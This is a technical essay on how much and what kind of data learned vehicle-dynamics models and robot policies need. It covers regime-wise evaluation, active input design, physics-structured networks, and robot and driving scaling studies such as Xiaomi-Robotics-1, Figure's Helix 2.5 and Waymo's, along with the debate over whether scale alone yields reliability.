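### Testing by regime

The average error can hide improvement in the situations that matter most. Suppose 99 per cent of the test moments are gentle driving with an error of 1, and 1 per cent are near the grip limit with an error of 10. The average is 1.09. New data that halved the error near the limit would lower the average only to 1.04, and the learning curve would look flat.

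Rare situations can also make a curve fall slowly. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) analyses a learner that masters each situation the first time it occurs. With 100 equally common situations, the chance of meeting an unmastered one after D recordings is about e^(−D/100), which is 0.7 per cent after 500. If instead the frequency of the k-th most common situation is proportional to k^(−1.5), the chance falls as a power law with exponent 1/3, so halving it takes eight times as much data.

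An engineer can divide the test data by speed, sideways acceleration, surface or site, and draw a separate learning curve for each group. If the error is flat for gentle driving but still falling for hard cornering, the engineer should record more hard cornering.

Han, Talia and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics Models in the Aggressive Off-Road Driving Regime*, tested models this way. They took about 2,000 simulated four-second runs over mildly uneven ground, at about 8 m/s, and fitted bell curves to the runs' largest and smallest accelerations. They then scored new runs by how far their accelerations lay outside those curves, so a high score meant unusually aggressive driving. For each run, they recorded the largest error during a rollout.

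The team compared a bicycle model whose tyres never slip, a bicycle model with a tyre curve, and a neural network that also received a map of the ground under the vehicle. All three became less accurate as driving grew more aggressive, and the simpler models lost accuracy faster. The network had trained on the initial runs, so its growing error may partly reflect unfamiliar data. But the bicycle models rely mainly on equations, so their growing error suggests that aggressive motion is harder to predict as well as rarer.

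### Adding volume and variety separately

To compare volume with variety, the engineer trains three models: one on her current data, one on that data plus five hours of the same driving, and one on that data plus five hours under new conditions. The last two must train for the same number of steps. If only the new conditions help, a lack of variety was limiting the model. If both additions help equally, she can record whichever is cheaper.

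In the cable study by Streloke and colleagues, more varied data gave better results than less varied data of the same size. The engineer should also report results for the old and new conditions separately, because new data can improve results in one and worsen them in the other.

### Finding what the data leave undetermined

For a model that is linear in its unknowns, the information matrix shows which measurements are missing. In the painted-line example, if the driver adds random steering with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the usual correction, the largest eigenvalue grows by about 2.7 per time step and the smallest by only 0.005.

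The eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue shows which motion is missing from the data, in this case steering that differs from the driver's usual correction. Recording for ten times as long multiplies the smallest eigenvalue by ten, while raising the random steering to a standard deviation of 1 multiplies it by about 85. The eigenvalues depend on the units, so the engineer should rescale every input to a comparable range before computing them.

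One can train two neural networks on separate halves of the data and compare their predictions. If the predictions typically differ by D, then about D²/2 of each network's squared error is due to chance in which recordings it received. For example, if the error is 0.50 and D is 0.10, chance accounts for 0.005 of the squared error of 0.25, and removing all of it would lower the error only to 0.495. More data should help in regions where the networks disagree widely. If they nearly agree but the error is still large, the cause is probably a hidden variable, sensor noise or the wrong kind of model.

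An ensemble trained on the same data gives a similar but weaker signal, because every member's training data has the same gaps. In either version, all the models can agree on a wrong prediction.

### Looking for a hidden variable

If an unmeasured quantity such as friction or load stays the same throughout a drive, the model's errors will keep the same sign. For example, the braking model that learned an average of dry road and ice underpredicts the speed lost in each tenth of a second by 0.34 m/s on every dry drive and overpredicts it by 0.34 m/s on every icy drive. Errors from purely random disturbances would change sign from one moment to the next. A biased sensor or a wrong equation can also cause persistent errors, so the pattern is a reason to investigate further.

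The next step is to add the last few states and actions to the model's inputs and retrain. If the error floor drops, this history contains information that the current state lacks. The improvement may come from a hidden variable, but history also helps a model average out sensor noise and correct for delayed commands. To tell these explanations apart, the engineer can give the model a suspected variable directly. In *Learning the Right Abstraction*, for example, the model receives both a window of past motion and a label for rigid or soft ground, because similar states and commands lead to different motion on the two.

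If history makes no difference, there may be no hidden variable, or the recorded motion may carry no trace of one. In the second case, only a new sensor or a different manoeuvre can help. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for driving and robot policies. It divides the performance lost on a new vehicle into three parts, caused by missing sensor information, late outputs and unfamiliar conditions. Extra local data can reduce only the last.

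On a full-scale vehicle, the factory camera did not meet the policies' requirements, so the team had to add another. The two candidates with the highest benchmark scores were too slow for the control loop, and neither completed a trip. The team also fine-tuned their selected policy on local data. This lowered its offline error, but they rejected the fine-tuned version after a closed-loop test.

### Choosing informative inputs

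Once the engineer knows what is missing, she can design a drive to record it. Control theorists have studied input design since the 1970s. They often aim to choose commands that maximize the smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix for a given input energy. But the best commands depend on the system she is trying to identify.

Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2020), in *Active Learning for Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems*, deal with this by alternating between estimation and design. Their algorithm works as follows:

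1. Send random commands for a short time and estimate A by least squares.
2. Use the estimate to calculate which repeating pattern of commands, within the energy limit, would raise the smallest eigenvalue most.
3. Apply that pattern, with some random noise added, for three times as long as the previous stage.
4. Estimate A again from all the data and return to step 2.

They proved that, for a stable system whose B is known, the amount of data this needs comes within a constant factor of the theoretical minimum as the required confidence rises. Random commands cannot always match it, even with the best variances. In one example with d slowly fading states, random commands need about d times as much data.

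In the one-number system, suppose a = 0.9 and the command and the disturbance each have variance 1. Random commands partly cancel one another, so the state's variance is about 10.5. A command that rarely reverses keeps pushing the state the same way, so the variance approaches 105. Estimating a to within 0.01 then takes about 950 steps with random commands and about 100 with commands that rarely reverse.

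But the slow commands also push the state about three times as far. The information about a is the sum of x², so this advantage disappears if the limit is the size of the arena rather than the energy of the commands.

In nonlinear systems, random commands may also never reach the states that matter. *Active Learning for Nonlinear System Identification with Guarantees* (Mania, Jordan and Recht, 2020) gives an example in which half of the state carries over at each step and a command of length at most 1 is added. The system behaves differently once the state is longer than 1.5. Starting from zero, three full-strength commands in the same direction bring the state's length to 1, 1.5 and then 1.75. Random commands rarely line up this way, and the chance that they do shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. Similarly, rapid random steering may never hold a car in a turn long enough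 to reach the grip limit.

Their algorithm assumes that the next state is a weighted sum of known features of the state and command, plus noise. It finds the least-measured combination of features and uses the current model to plan a path to a state where that combination is large. It then follows the path with feedback, takes any informative measurement available on the way, and refits the model. The guarantee has the form

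error ≤ (noise / controllability) × √(dimension × planning horizon / data points)

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Controllability measures how strongly commands can excite the least-measured combination, and the planning horizon is the number of steps this takes. The horizon appears because the proof guarantees only one useful measurement per planned path.

The method needs smooth, bounded features, small noise, a planner that always finds a path, and enough initial data for a rough model. For a real car, that data would have to come from cautious driving. The theory has no safety limits, so an engineer would have to add them before letting the algorithm steer towards a skid.

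Designing the inputs does not always reduce the amount of data needed. *High Effort, Low Gain* (Chatzikiriakos, Jamieson and Iannelli, 2025) studies a problem in which an engineer only has to decide which of several known candidate models is true, such as a dry-road model or an icy-road one. In one example, the candidates differ in a single number, the system has one command, and random commands are already optimal. If the system also has d unrelated states, each with its own command, random commands put most of their energy into parts that are already known, and they need about d + 1 times as much data as designed commands when disturbances are small.

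### Pruning a driving dataset

A team can check whether it needs all the data it has without recording more. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Are All Data Necessary?*, did this with one million samples from nuPlan, a large set of real driving logs. They divided the area around the car into grid cells, counted how often the recorded paths passed through each, and calculated the entropy of the counts, which is high when the paths are spread evenly over many cells. Their algorithm starts with a random subset, goes through the remaining samples in batches, and keeps the samples in each batch that raise the entropy most. This mainly removes repeated samples of the car standing still or driving straight.

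They then trained a policy that imitates human driving, and tested it in simulation, where its own choices determined what happened next. The table shows its overall driving score:

| Data removed | Chosen by entropy | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2 | 84.2 |
| 20% | 82.6 | 82.0 |
| 30% | 83.5 | 74.7 |
| 40% | 84.5 | 78.0 |
| 50% | 79.1 | 72.8 |

Removing 40 per cent of the samples by entropy did not lower the score. But the scores are quite noisy, since removing 30 per cent at random did more harm than removing 40 per cent at random. The team had also shrunk the network from 4.1 million parameters to 300,000 to imitate having plenty of data. The full-sized network might have benefited from the discarded samples.

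The result is for a policy, and a dynamics model might need different samples. This method does not distinguish between two drives along the same path, even if one was on ice. A better criterion for a dynamics model would be how much each sample increases the smallest eigenvalues of the information matrix.

### Physical structure in place of data

Knowledge of physics can replace some of the data a model would otherwise need. It reduces the number of unknowns and fixes the shape of the model where there are few recordings. For example, 23 well-spread readings were enough to estimate a tyre's stiffness and friction with the brush model, because its formula determines the rest of the curve.

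In *Model-Structured Neural Networks to Control the Steering Dynamics of Autonomous Race Cars*, Piccinini, Mungiello and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on a full-size driverless racing car. Their networks solve the reverse of a dynamics problem, taking the planned speeds and accelerations for the next 0.45 seconds and outputting the steering angle that should produce them.

The structured network starts from the steering angle that geometry alone would require. It then adds corrections for different ranges of acceleration and speed, based on the equations of vehicle dynamics. The generic network has almost the same number of parameters, about 160, but no built-in physics. The team trained both on up to three sectors of one lap and measured the typical steering error on a faster lap with different tyres.

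| Training data | Generic network | Structured, no speed correction | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sector | 0.327° | 0.115° | 0.097° |
| 2 sectors | 0.229° | 0.097° | 0.091° |
| 3 sectors | 0.217° | 0.109° | 0.103° |

With one sector, the structured network's error was less than a third of the generic network's. Adding sectors helped the generic network but made little difference to the structured one. With three sectors, the structured network was still twice as accurate. The networks were about the same size, so the structured network's advantage came from using physics to arrange its parameters.

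The gap may be somewhat overstated. The team used the faster lap to choose the structured network's settings and to decide when to stop training, so that lap was not a fully independent test. The generic network's results also varied widely with its random starting weights.

### When the assumed structure is wrong

A wrong assumption creates an error floor. Suppose a physics model has 3 unknowns but its shape is slightly wrong, which adds 0.01 to its squared error. A flexible model has 60 unknowns and no such error. If the noise variance is 1, their squared errors after N readings are roughly

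3/N + 0.01 and 60/N

The physics model is ten times better than the flexible model at 300 readings (0.02 against 0.2), equal at 5,700 and ten times worse at 60,000. An engineer can fit both models and compare their learning curves. If the physics model has levelled off while the flexible one is still improving, the physics model's assumed structure is probably limiting its accuracy.

In a mild case from the racing study, the car's steering response changes with speed, probably because of aerodynamic forces. Leaving out the speed correction raised the error by 19 per cent with one sector and 6 per cent with three, but the network was still far better than the generic one.

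Some assumptions are easy to overlook. In *Fine-Tuning Hybrid Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Vehicle Dynamics Model Estimation*, Fang and Yu (2024) use a smaller dataset to retrain some layers of a racing-car model that has physics built in. They assume a flat surface, no delay in the commands, and tyre parameters within preset ranges. If a worn tyre's true value fell outside its range, the model could not learn it from any recording.

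The straight-line tyre model fails gradually. Bou Ghosn, Polack and de La Fortelle (2025), in *Model Validity in Observers*, compared four common vehicle models with an Audi A6 and found serious errors beyond a certain sideways acceleration. Some earlier researchers they cite trusted the straight-line model up to 0.4 g, while others trusted it only up to 0.2 g.

Differences in friction could account for some of that disagreement. Compared with the brush model's curve, a straight line with the same initial slope overestimates the side force by 23 per cent at 0.44 g on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.9, and at only 0.24 g on a wet road with a coefficient of 0.5.

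Ignoring slip increases prediction error more off road. Han and colleagues also compared their three models on a simulated dataset and on recordings from a full-size Polaris off-road vehicle, driven at up to 14 m/s on trails, slopes and grass. The table gives the largest position error in rollouts of four to five seconds, averaged over runs.

| Model | Simulated driving | Real driving |
|---|---|---|
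| Bicycle model, no slip | 22.2 m | 28.7 m |
| Bicycle model with a tyre curve | 11.6 m | 16.5 m |
| Neural network with terrain map | 10.4 m | 11.4 m |

The tyre curve roughly halved the error in both cases, and the network improved on it more clearly on the real vehicle. Han and colleagues suggest that the bicycle models did poorly there because they kept friction constant across grass, dirt and rock. However, adding the tyre curve increased the velocity error in simulation from the no-slip model's 2.86 m/s to 3.27 m/s, because small errors in acceleration accumulated over the rollout.

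## What do scaling studies of robots and self-driving cars find?

Most scaling studies of robots and cars train policies, which output actions, or models that predict future camera images. Few train dynamics models. Exponents from policies and image models cannot forecast the learning curve of a model that predicts a car's speed and yaw rate. The power laws of Abuduweili and colleagues are closer evidence for that curve. But studies of policies and image models share some problems with studies of dynamics models. Extra hours of data usually add volume and variety together, a curve can bend beyond the range of the experiment, and the error that teams plot differs from the result they want to improve.

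For a policy, that error is usually the offline action error, the squared difference between the policy's action and the one a person took in a held-out recording. It resembles a dynamics model's one-step error. Teams want a high success rate, the share of attempts a robot completes when its own actions determine what happens next.

In 2024 the evidence was mostly indirect. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, pooled results from 327 papers and found that performance on robot tasks followed power laws in data, model size and computing power. It improved faster than on language tasks, though from a low level. But the papers used different robots, tasks and scoring, so the pooled exponents mix the effect of scale with differences between laboratories. Newer studies train one kind of model on several amounts of data and keep the rest of the procedure fixed.

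### Handheld recordings, from 2,500 to 20,000 hours

Guo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, did this with a vision-language-action model, a policy that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs a short sequence of movements. People recorded the training data with handheld grippers, without a robot. The full set holds more than 100,000 hours, but to limit computation the team ran its scaling test on about 20,000. They trained a network with 5 billion parameters on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of that subset.

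Offline action error was lower with more data. With the two smallest portions of the data, the error on held-out recordings fell and then rose during training, a sign of overfitting, so the team stopped those runs early. With the two larger portions, the error fell throughout training.

The team then gave every network the same further training on robot recordings and tested it on real robots. The four tasks, which included storing shoes and tidying a sofa, appeared in the robot recordings, but the rooms and objects were new. For comparison, the team also trained a network without the handheld recordings.

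| Hours of handheld recordings | Success rate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 74% |
| 2,500 | 53% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 31% |
| 20,000 | 75% | 25% |

The largest gain came from the first 2,500 hours, although the network trained on them had begun to overfit by the offline measure. After that, the failure rate fell roughly as a power law with an exponent of 0.3, so halving it takes about ten times as much data. On that trend, reaching a failure rate of 12.5 per cent would take about 200,000 hours, and reaching 1 per cent about 900 million. Three points are too few to support a forecast that distant, but they show that getting from 75 per cent success to reliable performance would take far more data.

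The measurements are also noisy. If each network made about 50 attempts, the standard error of the 6-point gain from the last doubling would be about 9 points. The evidence is much stronger for the overall rise than for Guo and colleagues' conclusion that success is still climbing at the top of the range.

They also varied the size of the network while keeping the 20,000 hours fixed. Versions with about 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion parameters succeeded in 61, 75 and 79 per cent of attempts. Offline error varied less with network size than with the amount of data, and the team concluded that data was the main bottleneck.

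Success rates also depend heavily on the test. On RoboCasa365, a benchmark of simulated kitchen tasks, the team's model completed 80 per cent of single-step tasks and 57 per cent of the multi-step tasks it had trained on. It completed 32 per cent of the multi-step tasks it had not trained on, more than double the best earlier result of 15 per cent.

### A model that predicts images and actions

*Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (Zhao, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to dynamics modelling. Like UniWAM, its network, E2EWAM, predicts both actions and future images. In small runs with 245 hours of data, adding image prediction to action training raised success from 2 to 27 per cent on simulated tasks with altered lighting, backgrounds, camera positions and layouts.

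For the scaling test, the team built five datasets of 200, 400, 800, 1,600 and 3,000 hours from six collections of robot recordings. Each dataset contained all the smaller ones and had the same mix of tasks. Every network had 1.6 billion parameters and trained for 32,000 steps, so the amount of computation was fixed and only the data varied. The 32,000 steps are about one pass through the largest dataset and 15 through the smallest.

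Offline action error fell by a roughly constant amount each time the data doubled, as UniWAM's validation loss did. The team then fine-tuned each network on five real tasks: sorting waste, folding clothes, moving a USB plug between ports, making iced tea and placing a ring on a rotating platform. They tested the robots in conditions that differed from training, with unfamiliar objects or backgrounds, or with the platform turning faster than in any demonstration. Average success rose from 8 per cent with 200 hours of data to 37 per cent with 3,000, or about 7.5 percentage points per doubling.

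The rotating platform task depends most directly on dynamics, because the robot must judge the platform's speed from recent images and predict where the post will be when it lets go. In a separate comparison with two other leading policies, Zhao and colleagues found that E2EWAM timed the release more accurately at the unfamiliar speed, but the task remained hard for all three.

### Helix 2.5 in 30 unfamiliar homes

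Figure, a company that builds humanoid robots, argues in *Introducing Index* that generalisation is a data problem. It also describes Index, a dataset of physical activity that it collects from people through a phone app. According to Tencent Tech's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, Index grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, or about 50,000 hours a day. At that rate, two days of recordings would exceed Xiaomi's whole collection.

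On 17 September 2026, Figure published *Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*, a report on a policy first trained only on Index. Figure's founder, Brett Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and that its robots were working there without further training. The robots had learned three tasks from data recorded elsewhere, with a separate fine-tuned policy for each task, but the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to them.

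One of the two experiments in Figure's report tested scaling. The company trained four networks on one, two, four and eight times a base amount of Index data, keeping the network's size and the later robot training fixed, and measured how well each network predicted the robot's next action. The prediction error fell smoothly as the data increased. A curve fitted to the results from the three smaller datasets predicted the result for the largest to within 0.54 per cent of the total change. The forecast was precise, but it extended only one doubling beyond the data used to fit it. A similar forecast would have failed in the spring experiment by Gernandt and colleagues.

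The home experiment measured success, but only for two networks, one pretrained on Index and one started from random weights, with otherwise identical training. Park's summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), gives the counts from Figure's chart. With pretraining, 237 of 420 trials succeeded, or 56 per cent. Without it, 35 of 420 did, or 8 per cent, though Figure's text gives the lower rate as 9 per cent.

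The scoring was strict. The robot had to put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, fold four towels and put them in a basket, or place two pillows and both sides of a duvet correctly. One missed item, a missed time limit or a safety intervention by a person made the whole trial a failure. If the items in a trial succeed or fail independently, the counts imply these success rates for single items:

| Task | Items | Whole trial, without Index | Whole trial, with Index | Single item, without Index | Single item, with Index |
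|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy toys | about 14 | 5% | 40% | 81% | 94% |
| Fold towels | 4 | 9% | 62% | 54% | 89% |
| Make the bed | 4 | 11% | 67% | 58% | 91% |

Toys had the highest success rate per item but the lowest per trial, because each trial has so many chances to fail. To complete the toy task in 90 per cent of trials, the robot would have to succeed with 99.2 per cent of toys, so its failure rate per toy would have to fall about eightfold.

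The gap between 8 and 56 per cent is far too large to be chance, even though the 14 trials in each home were not independent. It shows that recordings of people can teach a humanoid robot skills that carry over to new homes. It does not show how success depends on the amount of Index data, because Figure reported success for only one amount. According to Tencent Tech, none of the three tasks made up more than 1.9 per cent of Index, so the pretraining was not simply practice for the test, but 1.9 per cent of 100,000 hours would still be 1,900 hours of a single chore.

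### Two objections to Figure's claim

Other roboticists criticised the results within days. GeekPark, a Chinese technology outlet, reports two of their objections in *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026).

Tony Zhao, who runs the home-robot company Sunday Robotics, argued that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation, and that Figure's robot fails nearly half the time. In a home with fragile objects, children and pets, people can't leave a robot alone if it only sometimes finishes a chore. Zhao's company, which has a rival product, reports that its system folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1 per cent. GeekPark warns against a direct comparison because a single Figure trial involved four towels. Converting Figure's result to a success rate per towel gives 89 per cent, which is closer but still lower. The garments and conditions may also have differed.

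Nikolai Ensslen, co-founder of the motion-control company Synapticon, is also developing humanoid robots. He praised Figure for publishing its success rate but said the rate proves that imitation learning does not generalise. He considers a system to generalise only if it works every time in a new place.

Under that definition, a robot can fail because the home is unfamiliar, or because the chore is long and it sometimes drops things even in a home it knows. Separating these causes requires a comparison with a robot that knows the home. Figure compared Helix 2.5 with a policy for the same task from its previous system, Helix 02, which had trained on data from the place where it worked. According to Tencent Tech, Helix 2.5 reached a similar success rate with half as much task data. This suggests that much of the remaining failure comes from unreliability rather than unfamiliar surroundings.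 The result supports Zhao's objection more than Ensslen's, although Figure ran the comparison itself and covered only one task.

Figure has a large financial interest in the opposite reading, that more scale would fix the remaining failures. GeekPark reports that Figure has committed 3.5 billion dollars to computing power, which will look sensible if success climbs steadily as Index grows. The published curve doesn't show whether it will, because it plots prediction error rather than success.

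### Driving

Driving companies have far more data than robot companies, because every car in a fleet records as it drives. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 500,000 hours of driving by Waymo, the robotaxi company. Its networks predict how the vehicles and people in a scene will move, and plan a path for Waymo's own car. This is nearer to dynamics modelling than robot manipulation is, but the networks mainly learn what drivers and pedestrians choose to do, which gives little information about how a tyre behaves at the limit of grip.

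Error fell as a power law in the computing power used for training. The study also found that, as the computing budget grows, the network should grow 1.5 times as fast as the amount of data. For ten times the computing power, that means a network about 4 times as large and about 2.5 times as much data. Guo and colleagues, with 25 times fewer hours, found that data was the tighter limit. The two results are compatible, since the best balance depends on how much data a team already has.

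The Waymo study also tested its models in closed-loop simulation, where results improved with scale too. Training loss correlated strongly with the evaluation scores. Together, these findings are evidence that offline progress can carry over to behaviour. However, a simulator can only test situations that it reproduces, and an average improvement does not show how often a car meets a rare situation that it handles badly.

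*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann et al., 2025) used much less data, from 16 to 8,192 hours. Its network turns sensor readings directly into a driving plan. The study also used both kinds of test, comparing the plans with recorded drives and running them in closed-loop simulation, to estimate how much more data a given improvement requires.

### General language models as robot controllers

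The data added in all these studies are recordings of physical activity, but robots may also improve because general models improve. GeekPark reports that GPT-6 has changed what some roboticists expect from generalisation, because it can attempt a task it has not trained for, observe the result and correct itself. General language models rank first and second in robot control on the Robot Intelligence Index of November 2026, but the top model fully completes only about one in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks. The index's publisher sells evaluations, so it stands to benefit from the attention such rankings attract.

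The ranking weakens the assumption that hours of robot data are the only quantity worth plotting. These models learned mostly from text, images and code, so a forecast based on robot hours alone would have missed their progress. However, the ranking does not show how performance depends on a model's size or training data.

### From offline error to success

In the studies by Guo and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Waymo's researchers, more data or computing power lowered offline error and improved performance in use. Within one family of models, then, a lower offline error is a reasonable sign of a better policy, but a poor guide to how much better, for several reasons.

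People do the same task in different ways, so a policy with lower prediction error can perform the task worse. Suppose half the people in the recordings reach past a cup 5 cm to its left and half reach 5 cm to its right. A policy that always aims for the middle is always 5 cm off, so its mean squared error is 25 cm², and it knocks the cup over every time. A policy that picks a side at random, as people do, matches the recording half the time and is 10 cm off the other half. Its mean squared error is 50 cm², but it never touches the cup. Many modern policies, including Xiaomi's, start from random noise and can commit to one side. Xiaomi's pretraining also gives the network a description of how the scene should change, which removes some of the ambiguity.

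Another reason concerns models that predict images in a compressed form that they learn themselves. Zhao and colleagues found that such a model can lower its error by making the target easier. Suppose the compressed description of an image patch is a fixed part plus α times a part that changes as things move. A predictor that simply copies the present description into the future has the error

α² × (mean squared change in the moving part)

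If training halves α, the error falls to a quarter even though the model has learned nothing new about motion and only describes it more faintly. In the team's 245-hour runs, the share of the description that changed over time shrank quickly during training. The standard safeguards did not prevent this, because they only keep different scenes distinguishable. When the team gave more weight to changes over time and ignored nearly still patches, success on the altered simulated tasks rose from 30 to 37 per cent. Their scaling curve avoids the problem because it plots the error in the robot's actions, which the model cannot redefine.

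Offline error is also an average, so it can hide changes in the few moments that decide success, such as the half-second when a gripper closes on a towel. In the Xiaomi test, more data helped most on tasks that depend on contact. The network trained without handheld recordings never completed the shoe task, while the one trained on 20,000 hours of them succeeded 75 per cent of the time.

Finally, success rates are as hard to extrapolate as other learning curves. Zhao and colleagues fitted success as a straight line against the logarithm of the hours. A power law for the failure rate that passes through the same two end points, 8 and 37 per cent, has an exponent of 0.14. Between 200 and 3,000 hours the two curves never differ by more than about 1.4 percentage points, which no realistic number of robot trials could detect. Beyond that range they separate:

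| Hours of robot data | Success, straight line | Success, power law for failures |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 37% | 37% |
| 60,000 | 70% | 59% |
| 3,000,000 | 112% | 77% |

The straight line must bend before it reaches 100 per cent, but the five measured points are not enough to tell where. Under the power law, halving the failure rate takes about 130 times as much data. If a team planned around the straight line and the power law held instead, its robot would still fail about two times in five after a twentyfold increase in data.

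## Would scaling alone make machines reliable in the physical world?

People who expect scaling alone to make robots and cars reliable may mean any of three things by scaling. The first is recording more hours of whatever a fleet already does. The second is recording data that keeps adding new places, surfaces, objects and motions. The third and broadest also includes larger networks, trial and error on real machines, and general models trained mostly on text and images.

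Few people argue that more of the same data would be enough. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by Gwern that Brian Potter considers influential in this area and quotes in *How to Train Your Robot* (2026), attributes intelligence to simple algorithms "applied to diverse experiences" at enormous scale. The idea included variety from the start. Web text is varied by default, but recordings of machines often aren't.

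### What each recipe can fix

The causes of error in a dynamics model respond differently to the three recipes:

| Cause of error | More of the same | More variety | More of everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Shrinks | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Motions missing from the data, such as skids | Remains | Shrinks if the new data contain them | Shrinks if trial and error reaches them |
| Commands that always follow the state | Remains | Shrinks if drivers react differently | Shrinks if the machine varies its commands |
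| Hidden variables | Remains | Remains without new inputs or memory | Shrinks if a general model can infer them from images |
| Sensor bias | Remains | Remains | Remains without better measurement |
| A model too simple for the physics | Remains | Can grow | Shrinks with a larger network |

Motions missing from the data are often easy to record once someone decides to record them. In the tyre example, 23 readings spread up to the limit of grip were as useful as about 490,000 from gentle driving. But the engineer had to know which motions were missing. Trial and error can find them without her, although the car will slide in the process.

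More varied training data can worsen a model's predictions when a variable that affects the outcome is hidden from it. Adding ice data worsened the braking model's dry-road predictions because the model had no memory from which to infer the road surface. Whether varied data helps therefore depends on the model's inputs, which the engineer has to choose however much data there is.

Sensor bias remains a problem under all three recipes. If "everything" includes better sensors, or a fitting method that allows for the noise, the claim is no longer about scale, and it does little to help a company decide whether to spend its next million dollars on data or on engineers.

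### Where the data would come from

Language models began with text that already existed. According to Potter, GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) from the internet, and the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the world held about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text. Robots have no comparable public stock, so someone has to make the data to train them.

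A common way to collect training data is teleoperation, in which a person uses controls to guide a robot through a task while a computer records the robot's state and camera images. A network then learns to predict the next action from the state and images. The recordings suit the robot well because they come from that same robot. But every hour of recording takes up a robot and a person, and the operator often can't feel what the robot is touching. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings is useful.

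The roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) estimates in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the data used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset he knew of held about one year of recordings and took just under a year to collect. At that pace, collecting a robot dataset as large as the vision-language model's would take about 100,000 years.

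That pace is already out of date. Figure's Index dataset grows by about 50,000 hours a day, which is 5.7 years of recordings. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years' worth would take 48 years, or between five and six if the rate doubled every year. However, Index records people's movements, while Goldberg's estimate was for video paired with robot motor commands. He thinks it is extremely difficult to recover precise three-dimensional motion from ordinary video, so he doesn't think the 35,000 years of video on YouTube close the gap. The gain from Index in Figure's home trials weakens this objection, but it doesn't show how many hours of human activity are worth one hour of robot data.

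Closing the gap might not be enough either. Xiaomi's trend implies that a 1 per cent failure rate would take 900 million hours of data, or about 100,000 years, which is roughly the size of the gap. On that trend, a robot with as much experience as a language model has text would still fail once in a hundred attempts.

Goldberg proposes putting robots to work on narrow tasks now, using conventional engineering wherever learning is unreliable, and collecting data as they work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, does this with package-sorting machines. Over four years they sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data, which works out to roughly 500 packages an hour. The machines drop a package "a few times an hour", so they fail on around half a per cent of packages, and people step in to help.

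This approach mostly produces similar data, because the task and the warehouse hardly change even though the parcels do. Goldberg expects companies to add related skills one at a time, as Ambi did when it moved from sorting packages to stacking them. He accepts that general learned models will eventually surpass engineered ones, so he and advocates of scale mainly disagree about how long that will take.

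### The case for scale

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, a November 2026 essay, Kyle Vedder expects robots to follow the path of language models. Vedder argues that scraping the web worked because, once duplicates were removed, almost every new page contained something new, so more data also meant more variety. Vedder calls the web a "Novelty Pump", although cleaning reduced one web crawl to about an eighth of its size, from 6.1 terabytes to 750 gigabytes. Robotics has no comparable source of new data, and Vedder describes the field as "science rich and data poor".

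General models may supply some of the missing variety. Vedder reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first publicly released vision-language model to train on both first-person recordings of people and teleoperation data, and that it can control robots on basic tasks without further training. In principle, a broadly trained model can learn that ice is slippery without skidding on it. It can also recognise ice in a camera image before the tyres reach it, so a variable that would otherwise be hidden becomes visible.

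General knowledge is less useful for predicting numbers. A model may have learned that wet and icy roads both lengthen braking distances, but a controller has to brake at the right time, and in the earlier examples the car needed two and a half times as much distance to stop on the icy road as on the wet one. Predicting that distance accurately still takes measurements from the particular car on the particular surface.

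Vedder doesn't think imitation will be enough, however large the dataset. A model trained only on observations can mistake a correlation for a cause, as in the painted-line example. Vedder proposes reinforcement learning, which varies the robot's actions much as control theorists vary the inputs. Having people correct the robot on every new task would take too much labour, so Vedder wants most of the practice to happen in "traditional" simulators, set up to match real places and objects.

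Goldberg objects that simulation works well for robots that fly or walk but is notoriously unreliable for handling objects. Contact depends on tiny deformations and on friction that changes from point to point, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) makes a similar distinction in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*. The company Figure taught a simulated robot to walk and transferred the result unchanged to a real one, but the method has worked less well for many other tasks.

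Building each simulation from recordings of the real task may narrow the gap. *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes this approach, which turns one physical task into many simulated versions, and its publisher, World Labs, sells it. But a simulator fitted to recordings is a dynamics model, so most of the causes in the table apply to it. If no recording contains a slipping cup, the simulator's friction is a guess. A policy that practises millions of times may then find a grip that works only in the simulator, just as planners find a model's mistakes. Varying the simulated friction at random protects against a wrong guess as long as the true value lies within the range tried. Vedder's plan would therefore need far fewer hours on real robots, but it would depend heavily on good system identification.

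### Touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks objects to the kind of data companies collect. Brooks founded the company behind the Roomba and now makes wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investors' money. He argues that earlier successes credited to learning from raw data relied on carefully engineered inputs. Speech recognition cuts sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and splits them into frequency bands, using techniques engineers developed for telephones. Image recognition uses a network structure inspired by the visual cortex. Language models receive text already divided into tokens.

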